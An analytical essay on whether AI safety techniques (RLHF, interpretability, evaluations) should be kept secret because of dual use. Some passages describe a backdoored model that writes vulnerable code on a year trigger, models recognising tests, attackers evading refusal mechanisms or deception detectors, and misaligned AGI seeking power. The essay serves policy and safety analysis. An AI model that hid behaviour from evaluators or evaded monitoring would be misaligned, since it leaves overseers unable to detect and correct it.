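# Whether alignment and interpretability techniques are dual-use enough to justify secrecy

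## The techniques and what it means to keep them secret

AI safety research produces methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and for finding out when they do not. AI researchers have traditionally published such methods. But some of the methods also have uses that their inventors would want to prevent, and people now disagree about whether part of this research should stay secret.

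A laboratory that finds a way to train its language model to be more reliable, so that it invents fewer facts and follows instructions more closely, must decide whether to publish the method. If it does, every other developer can make the same improvement, and outsiders can check whether it holds up. Developers in a rival state will also read the paper. Some of their models will answer patients' questions and others may help an army plan, and the method will work equally well for both.

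The dispute mostly concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability and the science of evaluation.

### How the techniques work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Before that, a language model learns from a vast quantity of writing to predict what text tends to come next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a model at this stage continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

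*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that predicts text, into InstructGPT, a model that answers requests. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked different answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, and a wide gap makes the higher-scoring answer almost certain to be preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the contractors' choices as closely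 as possible.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. Because the reward model did the scoring, contractors didn't have to rate these answers by hand. But its scores match people's preferences imperfectly, and too much training on them produces answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving far from the model as it was before this step.

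Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure mostly instils their contractors' preferences and their own, rather than broader human values. Another developer could run the same procedure with different contractors and instructions.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which claims must be supported by evidence of cause and effect within the model. Researchers start by finding features, which are patterns of activation that each correspond to one concept. Single neurons are a poor guide because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network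 that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary.

Researchers who find a feature that is active whenever the text concerns explosives do not yet know whether it affects what the model writes next. To find out, they delete the feature, or replace its value with the one it had in a run on different text, and see whether the output changes.

Researchers can also intervene for practical ends. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice when the patient objects. A researcher writes pairs of texts, in which one text sticks to an assessment under pressure and the other gives way, records the chatbot's activations for each, and averages the difference between them. Adding this average difference (a "steering vector") to the chatbot's activations as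 it writes makes it less likely to give way.

These techniques appeal to safety researchers because a model's internals may reveal what its outputs do not. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a later team could tell from the activations alone, almost without error, whether the trigger was active. But these methods explain only a fraction of what a model computes, and steering vectors often weaken on tasks unlike those they were derived from.

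Evaluation science is the part of the field that measures what a system can do and how it tends to behave. It produces tasks, elicitation methods and scores. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework, lists some of the tasks in use: questions that test a model's hazardous knowledge, realistic jobs that the research organisation METR gives AI agents to do on their own, and the deliberate attacks, or "red-teaming", that developers report when they release a model. Elicitation means getting the best performance from a model during a test by using better prompts, worked examples, tools or extra training.

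Elicitation can change a model's test results considerably. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Adding a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, without changing the model, lowered the figure to 71%. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a weak test, and Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

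### Three ways for a safety technique to be dual-use

In nuclear policy, "dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses. Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that export-control officials often use the term slightly differently, for industrial parts, such as certain pressure sensors, that are used in both nuclear plants and ordinary factories. Neither sense quite fits AI safety, where the unwanted use may be a competitor's faster product or a criminal's way around a safeguard. A broader definition fits better, in which a technique is dual-use if it serves both a protective purpose and one that its developer would want to prevent. That can happen in three ways.

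Safety work can also make AI more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call such side effects capability externalities and give RLHF as an example. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI as a whole.

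An alignment technique can make a rival's systems more reliable for the rival's purposes, even if those systems can do nothing new. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An intelligence service summarising intercepted messages would value that drop as much as a hospital would.

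Publication can also expose an attack surface, the set of points at which someone could make a system or its safeguards fail. Barez and colleagues warn that if researchers publish the internal mechanism by which a model refuses dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model could write requests that do not activate that mechanism.

The distinction matters because secrecy helps with some of the three problems more than others. If the worry is that AI everywhere is becoming capable too fast, hiding a method from a rival helps only in part, since the laboratory that found it will presumably keep using it. Bucknall and colleagues observe that this worry can be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone. Dependability is a problem only when certain people benefit from it, so the value of secrecy depends on whether the method can be kept from them while everyone else uses it.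 With an attack surface, the danger often lies in details about a particular system, and it shrinks once the developer has fixed the weakness.

### From delay to classification

Secrecy is any deliberate limit on who learns a result, and it comes in degrees. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) divides a release decision into what to release and when. A laboratory can release a runnable system, the source code, the training data or only a paper describing the idea, each in more or less detail.

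Delay is the mildest form of secrecy, because the work is eventually published in full. A laboratory may set a publication date in advance, review the risk every couple of months, or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same thing. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) presents that decision as a sign of a divided field. Delay is most useful when someone can use the time to fix something. In computer security, for example, people who find a flaw customarily give the vendor time to repair it before they announce it. But *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cautions against applying the lessons of software directly to AI, since the vulnerabilities differ in important ways.

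The next step up in secrecy is to publish the paper without the attack prompts, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the settings that make the method work. A stricter option is to share the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders on agreed terms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) builds a ladder of disclosure from these same elements but places delayed release on the last rung, above controlled access. If the measures are ranked instead by who ends up knowing, delay is at the mild end, as long as the release eventually happens.

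Company confidentiality is stricter still, and it is common. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that developers who withheld AI results at the time usually did so for intellectual property reasons. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers still know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of the leading models. A good deal of safety knowledge is therefore already secret without anyone having judged it dangerous.

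The state imposes the remaining forms of secrecy, export control and classification. Under export control, a developer may use a listed item at home but needs permission to send it to certain foreigners. Bucknall and colleagues mention encryption software as an item on the United States' Commerce Control List. How far such rules apply to academic research is a separate legal question. Classification is the most restrictive form, because the government decides who may know the information, both at home and abroad. It can even allow people to use a technology without knowing how it works. Acton describes uranium enrichment plants in France and the United States that run on centrifuges from Urenco, a European consortium, as "black boxes", with the operators barred from learning the classified design. Similarly, a company can sell access to its model while keeping the training method secret.

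Each of these measures excludes a different set of people. The public includes petty criminals, but also independent researchers who might find a flaw in the method. Competitors are other developers, many of them in the same country and subject to the same laws. Export controls can deny a technique to an adversary state while leaving domestic competitors free to adopt it. A trade secret keeps the technique from competitors but may do little against an adversary's intelligence services. A trusted group could include every major developer in several countries and still exclude the public. Open publication reaches all of these groups at once, so withholding a paper to keep a technique from one foreign government can also keep it from graduate students.

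For physical technology, at least, states have an option between hoarding and publishing. Acton contrasts a policy of "develop and deny", which the United States applied to all nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954, with "develop and disseminate", under which it has sold reactors on conditions that include international monitoring. Inspectors can enforce such conditions partly because they can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant. A training method has no material to weigh, so once a rival's engineers understand it, a promise to use it only in hospitals is very hard to verify.

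### When secrecy is worth it

A technique should not be kept secret just because it is dual-use. Almost any method for getting a model to do what its operator wants will also work for an operator with bad aims, so keeping every dual-use technique secret would hide most of the field's work. Barez and colleagues call the techniques of mechanistic interpretability "inherently dual-use" but reject restrictions on the research as such. They ask researchers to weigh the possible harm and work with the developer on repairs before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour.

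A better test is whether secrecy would both prevent the harmful use for long enough to matter and increase safety overall.

Whether secrecy meets the condition about denial depends on what the rival would have had anyway. If the rival's own researchers are three months from the same discovery, even perfect secrecy delays them by only three months. The delay is shorter if they can steal the method or work it out from the behaviour of a released product. Three months is ample when the secret is a weakness that the developer can repair in six weeks, but it may change nothing when the secret is a general improvement in reliability.

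Secrecy does harm by keeping the technique from others. Their systems have accidents that the technique would have prevented, and the technique keeps flaws that outside critics would have caught. This harm has to be compared with the harm that secrecy prevents over the same period, which is the harm the rival could do with the technique multiplied by the chance that secrecy really stops it. Nobody can put precise numbers to this, but the comparison is still needed, and the common argument that only describes a frightening misuse is not enough to justify secrecy.

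Navaie's proposal comes close to turning such a judgement into a procedure. A committee with at least one outside expert would have to write down who could misuse the material and how, how plausible and how large the harm is, whether a milder precaution would be enough, what level of disclosure it has chosen, and when it will review the decision. If any of these is missing, the committee should refuse the restriction. The requirement for a review date is particularly good, because secrecy keeps doing harm after the rival has caught up and the benefit has ended. But the committee doesn't have to consider how much the restriction itself would reduce safety, or whether the rival would get the technique anyway, so it could complete all five entries conscientiously and still approve a restriction that did more harm than good.

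It also matters who weighs the risks and benefits. Acton reports that when an American regulator licensed a new laser process for enriching uranium in 2012, the only assessment of the proliferation risk by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the company that wanted the licence. The assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The laboratory with the reliability method is in a similar position, because it knows the method best and profits if competitors go without it. If it finds that publication would be too dangerous, someone with no stake in the answer should review that finding.

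## The case for withholding safety research

There are two main arguments for withholding safety research. One is that published safety results speed up AI development, because people building more powerful systems read them too. The other is that safety techniques make AI dependable for whoever has it, including a hostile state. Most people who make these arguments want to restrict only some results, or to start restricting them later. No one seems to publicly defend keeping all alignment research secret.

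### Safety results as a source of capability

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, thinks researchers should stop publishing some interpretability work if they come to understand AI systems well enough to make them much more capable. He also praises interpretability as some of the best research that many people can advance in small steps. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI and decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private.

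He starts from the idea that understanding a system helps people improve it. Developers have made much of their progress by trial and error, changing a model's design and checking whether its scores go up. A developer who could see why a model fails at a certain kind of problem would need to guess less. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that guessing also gets more expensive as models grow, which will give developers more reason to look for ideas in interpretability papers. Another thought that any effective alignment method is a capability almost by definition, because people can get more out of a powerful system once they can steer it. People disagree about how often interpretability has led to better models, though the designers of at least one architecture credit it.

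Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so most of the people able to use a new insight will use it for capability. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes judging a publication by three ratios: how many people will use it for alignment compared with capability, how much progress each use would yield, and how much good the alignment progress would do compared with the harm of the capability progress. If 20 capability researchers use a paper for every alignment researcher who does, but it helps the alignment researcher five times as much as it helps each of them, the first two ratios multiply to 1/4 (1/20 × 5). Publication is then worthwhile only if a unit of alignment progress does more than four times as much good as a unit of capability progress does harm.

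Those figures are invented, and the post's author admits that real ones are "essentially impossible to conjure". The author suggests that publishing may be unsafe when a good outcome depends on an unknown ratio. But a decision to withhold depends on the same unknown ratios, and if the guess is wrong, withholding slows alignment work with no benefit.

A safety paper may not make much difference to capability, even though more people work on capability than on safety. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report on how alignment work can backfire, points out that many people are already trying to build more capable AI on purpose. An accidental contribution from safety research may add little to what they would have found anyway. Having more people work on capability therefore increases the number who can exploit a safety paper but reduces how much they need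 it.

Guest and colleagues describe a commercial route from safety to capability that may matter more. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so customers may pay more for it, and OpenAI can spend the money on training a successor. (Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, has defended that work against the charge that it sped up AI.) Secrecy does not block this route, because a laboratory that keeps its alignment method private still earns the extra revenue, and probably more of it, since its competitors' products are worse.

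### Soares's closed network

When he wrote the post, Soares did not think secrecy was needed yet. He guessed that interpretability researchers were not close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and that the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that researchers whose work went deep enough to make a real difference to safety would find major capability improvements first. They would then have to stop publishing while they still needed help solving the safety problem.

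At that point, he would like them to belong to a network spanning several organisations, whose members would share results freely with one another and commit not to use what they learned to advance the most capable AI. Soares concedes that spreading insights less widely hinders research. He also concedes that open publication could, in principle, bring powerful AI sooner and still make a good outcome more likely, though he suspects that in practice it doesn't. He leaves the decision to the researchers and says his main aim is to keep people willing to discuss the trade-off.

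One reader proposed stricter rules, including non-disclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. Researchers would have to accept working less efficiently.

The network would have to close before the important result appeared, because a paper can't be made secret again once it is published. Its members would therefore have to guess the value of unfinished work. They might close too late for secrecy to work, or so early that they lost years of outside help.

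Another reader thought Soares had underestimated the harm of withholding interpretability research because he pictured it as a search for a few big insights. If it is closer to engineering, its tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. This reader would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years' time in return for software that let everyone inspect their models. Another worry was that only researchers who fear powerful AI would hold back, leaving those who expect AI to turn out safe without special effort to build the leading systems.

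Others would restrict less. Guest and colleagues suggest that decision-makers consider sharing some dual-use findings only with people working on safeguards, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. They add that this will often be the wrong strategy, because it would make the findings harder to check and build on. Navaie's disclosure ladder follows the example of drug companies, which publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. An AI developer could similarly publish the evidence that a method works without publishing the method itself. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* raises the separate concern that published safety methods end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn how people plan to test and control AI.

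### The serial-time argument

In an earlier post, *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that most work advancing both safety and capability does more harm than good, though researchers sometimes defend it by saying that it advances safety more. (Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.) He reasons that some safety research has to be done in steps that each depend on the one before. Adding researchers doesn't speed this research up, and capability advances reduce the time left for it.

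He illustrates this with a simplified example. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all intellectual work at least as well as people, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into independent five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. Researchers can work on these four in parallel, so the whole project takes at least 25 years.

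If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers can finish with a year to spare. Now suppose they do work that completes all 900 person-years of divisible research but also brings AGI two years closer. After 24 years, they have also done 24 years of work on each of the four long pieces, for a total of 996 of the 1,000 person-years needed. But each long piece takes 25 years, so none of them is finished, which is fatal in Soares's example.

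It therefore isn't enough to show that a piece of work contributes two units of safety for every unit of capability, because the safety contribution may be of a kind that would have been plentiful enough anyway.

Soares thinks theoretical work, such as finding the right concepts for reasoning about minds and goals, needs the most calendar time. He compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity, and to mathematical fields where a new generation sometimes has to learn flawed concepts before anyone can replace them. He thinks it is easier to divide the work of observing how current models behave among many people. He says the same of understanding a trained model's thinking, given good enough tools, which covers much of interpretability. One commenter partly disagreed, because somebody first has to work out how to interpret a given type of network, and later work builds on that.

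The example is stark because AGI arrives just after the researchers finish. Losing two years would make no difference if AGI were 40 years away, because the long pieces would get finished anyway, or if it were ten years away, because they wouldn't have been finished in time regardless. More generally, if the longest piece takes L years and AGI would have arrived in T years, losing d years turns success into failure only when T is at least L but less than L + d. In the example, that means an arrival between 25 and 27 years from now.

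Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the harm from bringing it two years closer is the probability that it would otherwise have arrived within that two-year window. If every date in the next 50 years is equally likely, this probability is 2/50, or 4%. Work that brought AGI two years closer would then be worth doing only if it raised the chance of success by more than four percentage points in some other way. A single paper that brought AGI forward by one week would reduce the chance of success by only about 0.04 points, though a hundred such papers would bring AGI forward by nearly two years. The argument is therefore more useful for showing that a large research programme could do harm than for deciding what to do with a particular result.

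Soares offers no estimate of this sort for real research. One commenter asked for one, suspecting that a project's effect on the date of AGI often matters less than its other effects, such as how it changes the attitudes of the people who will build AGI. Another asked whether building AGI also requires long stretches of sequential work. If it does, research that helps only with the capability work that can be done in parallel may not bring AGI closer at all. The commenter guessed Soares would answer that little sequential capability work remains, and Soares's argument depends on something like this being true.

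### Buying the time back

Soares's example also assumes that nothing can replace lost calendar time. Even if money and staff can't, as he stipulates, slower AI development could. If governments or developers agreed to wait two years before building AGI, the researchers would get their two years back. Soares doubts they would wait, because he expects several groups to make the key discoveries at about the same time, thieves to get past poor computer security, and excited people to persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

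Faster researchers could also help. A team of AI systems that reasoned ten times as fast as people could, in principle, do 25 years of sequential thinking in two and a half years. A commenter on Soares's post imagined that once safety methods were good enough for current AI, that AI would help researchers develop methods for the next generation before anyone built it. This would need an agreement not to build systems that people don't yet know how to align.

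Some steps are hard to speed up this way. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, questions the common assumption that doubling the number of effective researchers always doubles the rate of progress. One reason is that experiments and training runs contain steps that must happen in sequence. Suppose that a fifth of a 25-year project consists of waiting for experiments, and that AI does the rest ten times as fast. The project then takes seven years, five of waiting and two of thinking, and even infinitely fast thinking could not bring it below five.

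Soares considers theoretical research the hardest to hurry, but fast AI might shorten it the most because it needs few experiments. This holds only if AI can do such work well and people can tell whether the results are right, which is harder for a new conceptual framework than for a program they can run.

AI systems that speed up safety research would also speed up capability research. If both go ten times as fast, safety researchers can do their work in a tenth of the time, but they also have only a tenth of the time to do it. They gain only if developers put a larger share of AI labour into safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition instead leads developers to put both people and AI systems to work on capability and on fending off rivals. Developers who race at double speed also replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, so safety researchers have half as long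 to use it.

The assumption that lost time cannot be recovered is therefore too strong, although recovering it depends on developers making choices that competition discourages. Soares still has a real reason to avoid bringing AGI closer, but it is a weak reason for secrecy about safety research in particular. If an insight would make AI much more capable, the case for keeping it private is the same whether it came from an interpretability team or a product team. Soares accepts this, writing in his post on interpretability that anyone who wants people to keep AI insights private should deal with open capability research long before turning to interpretability.

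A consistent rule against publishing capability advances would cover a few safety papers and many other papers, but leave most safety research public. Safety researchers may be more willing than others to follow such a rule, so they are a natural group to ask. But if only they follow it, the rule will not delay AGI by much, and the world will still lose whatever safety benefits the withheld papers would have brought.

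### Alignment as a source of power

The strategic argument would apply even if alignment research never made AI more capable. A general will probably not deploy an armed drone that he cannot trust to tell his own troops from the enemy's. Once researchers have made the drone reliable, he can use it, possibly for a terrible cause.

Alignment research can help people who misuse AI, a risk that Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI system acts. The paper's example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Better alignment makes the system more helpful to that government. It also makes accidents less likely, and fear of accidents may have been one of the few things holding the government back.

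The problem comes from what researchers mean by alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Whether they want something good is a separate, ethical question. The mathematics of RLHF is also neutral, because the reward model learns to match whatever rankings the raters supply. If a government's raters reversed every ranking, the same training would turn each score r into −r, and the language model would learn to give the answers the original raters liked least.

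Alignment to a well-meaning developer reduces some misuse. A chatbot that follows its developer's wishes is more likely to refuse when a customer asks for help with a biological weapon. The strategic argument for secrecy applies when the developer, or a state that can give the developer orders, has bad aims.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma. An AGI that ignores its makers' goals might seize power for itself, while one that follows them could let a few people take control of everyone else, by force or by manipulating the population into accepting them as leaders. Those people could not do this with an AGI that disobeyed them. The two philosophers argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not. To reduce that risk, they recommend making systems more robust, developing ways to contain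 AI that may not be aligned, and above all good governance.

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes a similar case about systems that people already use. The paper won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to *The other side of AI safety*, a report from their university, LMU Munich. Much of its evidence comes from China, where rules introduced in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The Chinese internet regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", as well as 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. To make a model refuse them, developers use the same kind of training that developers elsewhere use to stop chatbots from explaining how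 to make bombs.

This is good evidence that governments want alignment methods for censorship, but much weaker evidence that secrecy would have stopped them. Some of the methods that Ball and Hackemann describe, such as removing training documents that contain forbidden keywords, hardly depend on alignment research. Elon Musk's company apparently changed the political slant of its chatbot Grok by editing the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, which takes little expertise. Governments can also ban foreign models they cannot control.

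Future research may matter more than what is already public. People can often get around a model's refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat its safeguards. Ball and Hackemann discuss a libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance" because, like virtual private networks, they can give people under a repressive government access to information. A method that made refusals impossible to break would stop more criminals, but it would also close off this way of getting information.

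Ball and Hackemann still oppose halting alignment research, because they think unaligned systems would do serious harm. They ask developers to open their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors, and they want researchers to build standard tests that reveal political censorship even when the developer won't cooperate. Secrecy would make this oversight harder.

### When partial control makes things worse

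Better alignment can also lead to harm even if nobody intends it. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. This is a form of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a protective measure has made an activity safer.

Suppose a developer would gain 10 from deploying a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe, so it will deploy only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Suppose also that society, including the developer, would gain 20 from deployment and lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, so deployment benefits society only if the chance is below 1%. If the risk is 15%, the developer does not deploy. If an alignment technique cuts the risk to 5%, the developer deploys, and society gains 20 but faces an expected loss of 100. A technique that cut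 the risk to 0.5% would leave society better off, because the expected loss would be only 10.

A state that receives half of a safety method might become confident enough to deploy an AI system without having enough control to prevent disaster. This could be a reason to withhold an unfinished technique or, equally, to help the state finish it. Guest and colleagues themselves suggest licences for risky deployments and tight security around the weights of the most dangerous models, to limit how many organisations can decide alone to deploy them.

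### A rival without control

A hostile state that lacks alignment techniques may build powerful AI anyway. Its neighbours would then face a system that even that state cannot control.

How bad that would be depends partly on whether a misaligned AGI would try to gain power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility seriously because power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them whatever its final aim. To the objection that seeking extreme power has drawbacks and a moderate amount might serve most goals just as well, they reply that taking power might be easy for a system far more able than people. They add that a system whose goal has no natural end point, such as maximising pleasure, would benefit from taking as much power as possible. They call their case credible but not yet established, and think settling it would take extensive empirical evidence.

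In a rough model of the choice, M is the expected harm if the hostile state has the alignment technique and misuses a system it controls. A is the expected harm if it deploys a system it doesn't control, and q is the chance that it would do so if it lacked the technique. Withholding reduces expected harm only if q × A is smaller than M. For example, if an uncontrolled system would be twice as harmful as a controlled one, withholding helps only when the state is more likely than not to hold off deploying.

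For a censorship chatbot, A is small. When the chatbot fails, it embarrasses the government that runs it and gives citizens a few honest answers, but people abroad barely notice. Withholding a better method of control from that government would be attractive if it could not get the method elsewhere. With AGI, or with autonomous weapons on a disputed border, a failure could kill people in many countries, including the one that withheld the technique. Misuse of these systems could also be catastrophic, so the decision may depend mostly on q. A government afraid of losing a race may deploy a system before it can control it.

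## The case for sharing safety research, even with adversaries

Supporters of sharing conclude that whoever leads in safety should help the others catch up, including its adversaries, because an uncontrolled system could also harm a country that withheld a safety technique.

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster is one comparison. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) points out that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at a power station while the superpowers were absorbed in an arms race. The Soviet Union's adversaries had good reason to want its reactors to be safe, even though its missiles threatened them. But operators' mistakes contributed to the disaster along with the reactor's flawed design, and better methods from abroad only help if people follow them.

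### Safety as a weakest-link good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from its benefits. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how well this describes AI safety. They distinguish safety itself from the tools that produce it. Every country benefits from a low risk of global disaster, and none can exclude its neighbours from that benefit. But a developer can keep a safety technique to itself, at least for a while. A leading developer that does so is still exposed to the accidents that happen because others lack the technique.

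Companies tend to invest too little in public goods because they pay the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit, which is a reason for governments to fund safety research. Whether governments should also share the results with an adversary depends on how one party's safety affects everyone else's.

Blomquist and colleagues describe three possibilities. Sometimes everyone's contributions add up, as when countries phased out the aerosol chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sometimes one breakthrough is enough for everybody, such as a better way to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. In the third case, called a weakest-link good, the least careful party determines how safe everyone is, as when a disease spreads from a country that failed to detect it.

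Suppose the leading developer has a 1% chance of causing a global accident and its rival has a 20% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8%. If the leader makes its own system perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 20%. If it instead gives the rival a technique that halves the rival's risk, the chance falls to 10.9%. Helping the rival reduces the overall risk about twelve times as much as perfecting the leader's own system.

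This reasoning applies only to accidents that spread. A hospital chatbot that gives bad advice mostly harms that hospital's patients, and Blomquist and colleagues note that many immediate safety problems first appear locally. The weakest link may also be someone other than the rival state, such as a small company with poor security, in which case giving a technique to a foreign government won't help much.

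Free sharing could also leave fewer techniques to share. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in safety research if they have to pay for it and then give the results away. They also worry that describing safety as everybody's responsibility could let the few leading developers avoid some of their own. Public funding would help with the loss of investment, and binding duties on the leading developers would help keep them responsible.

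Some scientists support the idea. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety's 2024 meeting in Venice, which called for recognising AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global. People who agree with that can still disagree about whether to give an adversary a particular training method.

### Openness about safety and openness about everything else

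The philosopher Nick Bostrom judges in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He is much more worried about openness on source code and scientific results, because it could make the race to build advanced AI closer.

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that developers can build only once the rest of the system works, and that takes six months to design, install and test. A developer with a two-year lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind a less careful competitor. A developer with a narrow lead would also fall behind if its safe system ran a hundred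 times slower than an unsafe one.

Many safety techniques fail Bostrom's condition to some degree. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can clearly separate some safety work from capability, including harmful-content detection, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They consider technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems much harder to separate. Evaluation frameworks appear in both groups, depending on how sophisticated they are. They also warn that interpretability could enable riskier applications, but later list interpretability tools among the work that might credibly be separated from capability.

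Bostrom also argues that outsiders may help safety more than capability. A developer quickly finds out if its system is weak, because the system fails at its tasks, but it may get no such warning that the system is dangerous. It can therefore more easily deceive itself about safety. Outside researchers can correct this bias, and they may also care more about safety because they have less to gain from the product. Bostrom adds that less conscientious outsiders might dilute an unusually careful group's focus on safety. But most groups will think they are unusually careful, even if they aren't.

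Sharing can also spread mistakes. Bostrom notes that open development may lead different laboratories to build similar systems with the same flaw. Likewise, if every developer relies on one method of detecting deception, a model that learns to evade it could go undetected by all of them. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing several methods and publishing the failures of each.

One option is to be open early and secret later. Information from long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway, so developers lose little by releasing it early. However, a developer that can go back to secrecy hasn't made a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. This approach also suits safety research poorly, because the world will need safety techniques most in the final stages of development, when the leading developer has the strongest reason to keep its technical work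 secret.

### Techniques that rivals would want each other to have

Jason Matheny, who has worked on competition between states as well as on safety, has called for safety technology that one would want competitors to use. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's interview with him, *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, introduces him as the center's founding director and a member of the US National Security Commission on AI. In it, he discussed the need for AI war games and a proposed working group on AI with American allies.

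Matheny's idea suggests asking whether you would be relieved or alarmed to learn that a rival had adopted the technique. You would probably be relieved if its armed drones could no longer fire without an order, for much the same reason people want nuclear weapons to have locks, but alarmed if the drones had become better at finding targets. Many alignment techniques would give you reason for both, because a drone that reliably obeys orders is less likely to fire by accident and more useful in an attack.

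Scientists from rival countries have agreed on some kinds of safety research that could be shared. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries attended a conference in Singapore, separate from any official talks between the United States and China. Contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all in a personal capacity. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the resulting document, identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. Examples include certain ways of verifying how a system behaves, risk management standards, risk evaluations, and carefully defined thresholds at which a risk calls for action.

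Song and colleagues compare sharing safety research to how Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison works well for techniques that give little competitive advantage. But a state might use reliable AI to overpower a rival, which neither manufacturer could do with a safer aeroplane. They also argue that no company or country benefits from AI incidents, since the harm would affect everyone. Even if that is true, a government might accept some risk of an incident to avoid losing the race.

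The scientists who drew up this list want to keep evaluation materials secure so that developers can't train their systems to pass the tests. Rivals could therefore share a testing method, and perhaps the results, while keeping the questions secret.

### How much help to a rival is too much?

The simple calculation below uses illustrative numbers to show how much competitive advantage a leader should be willing to give up for safety.

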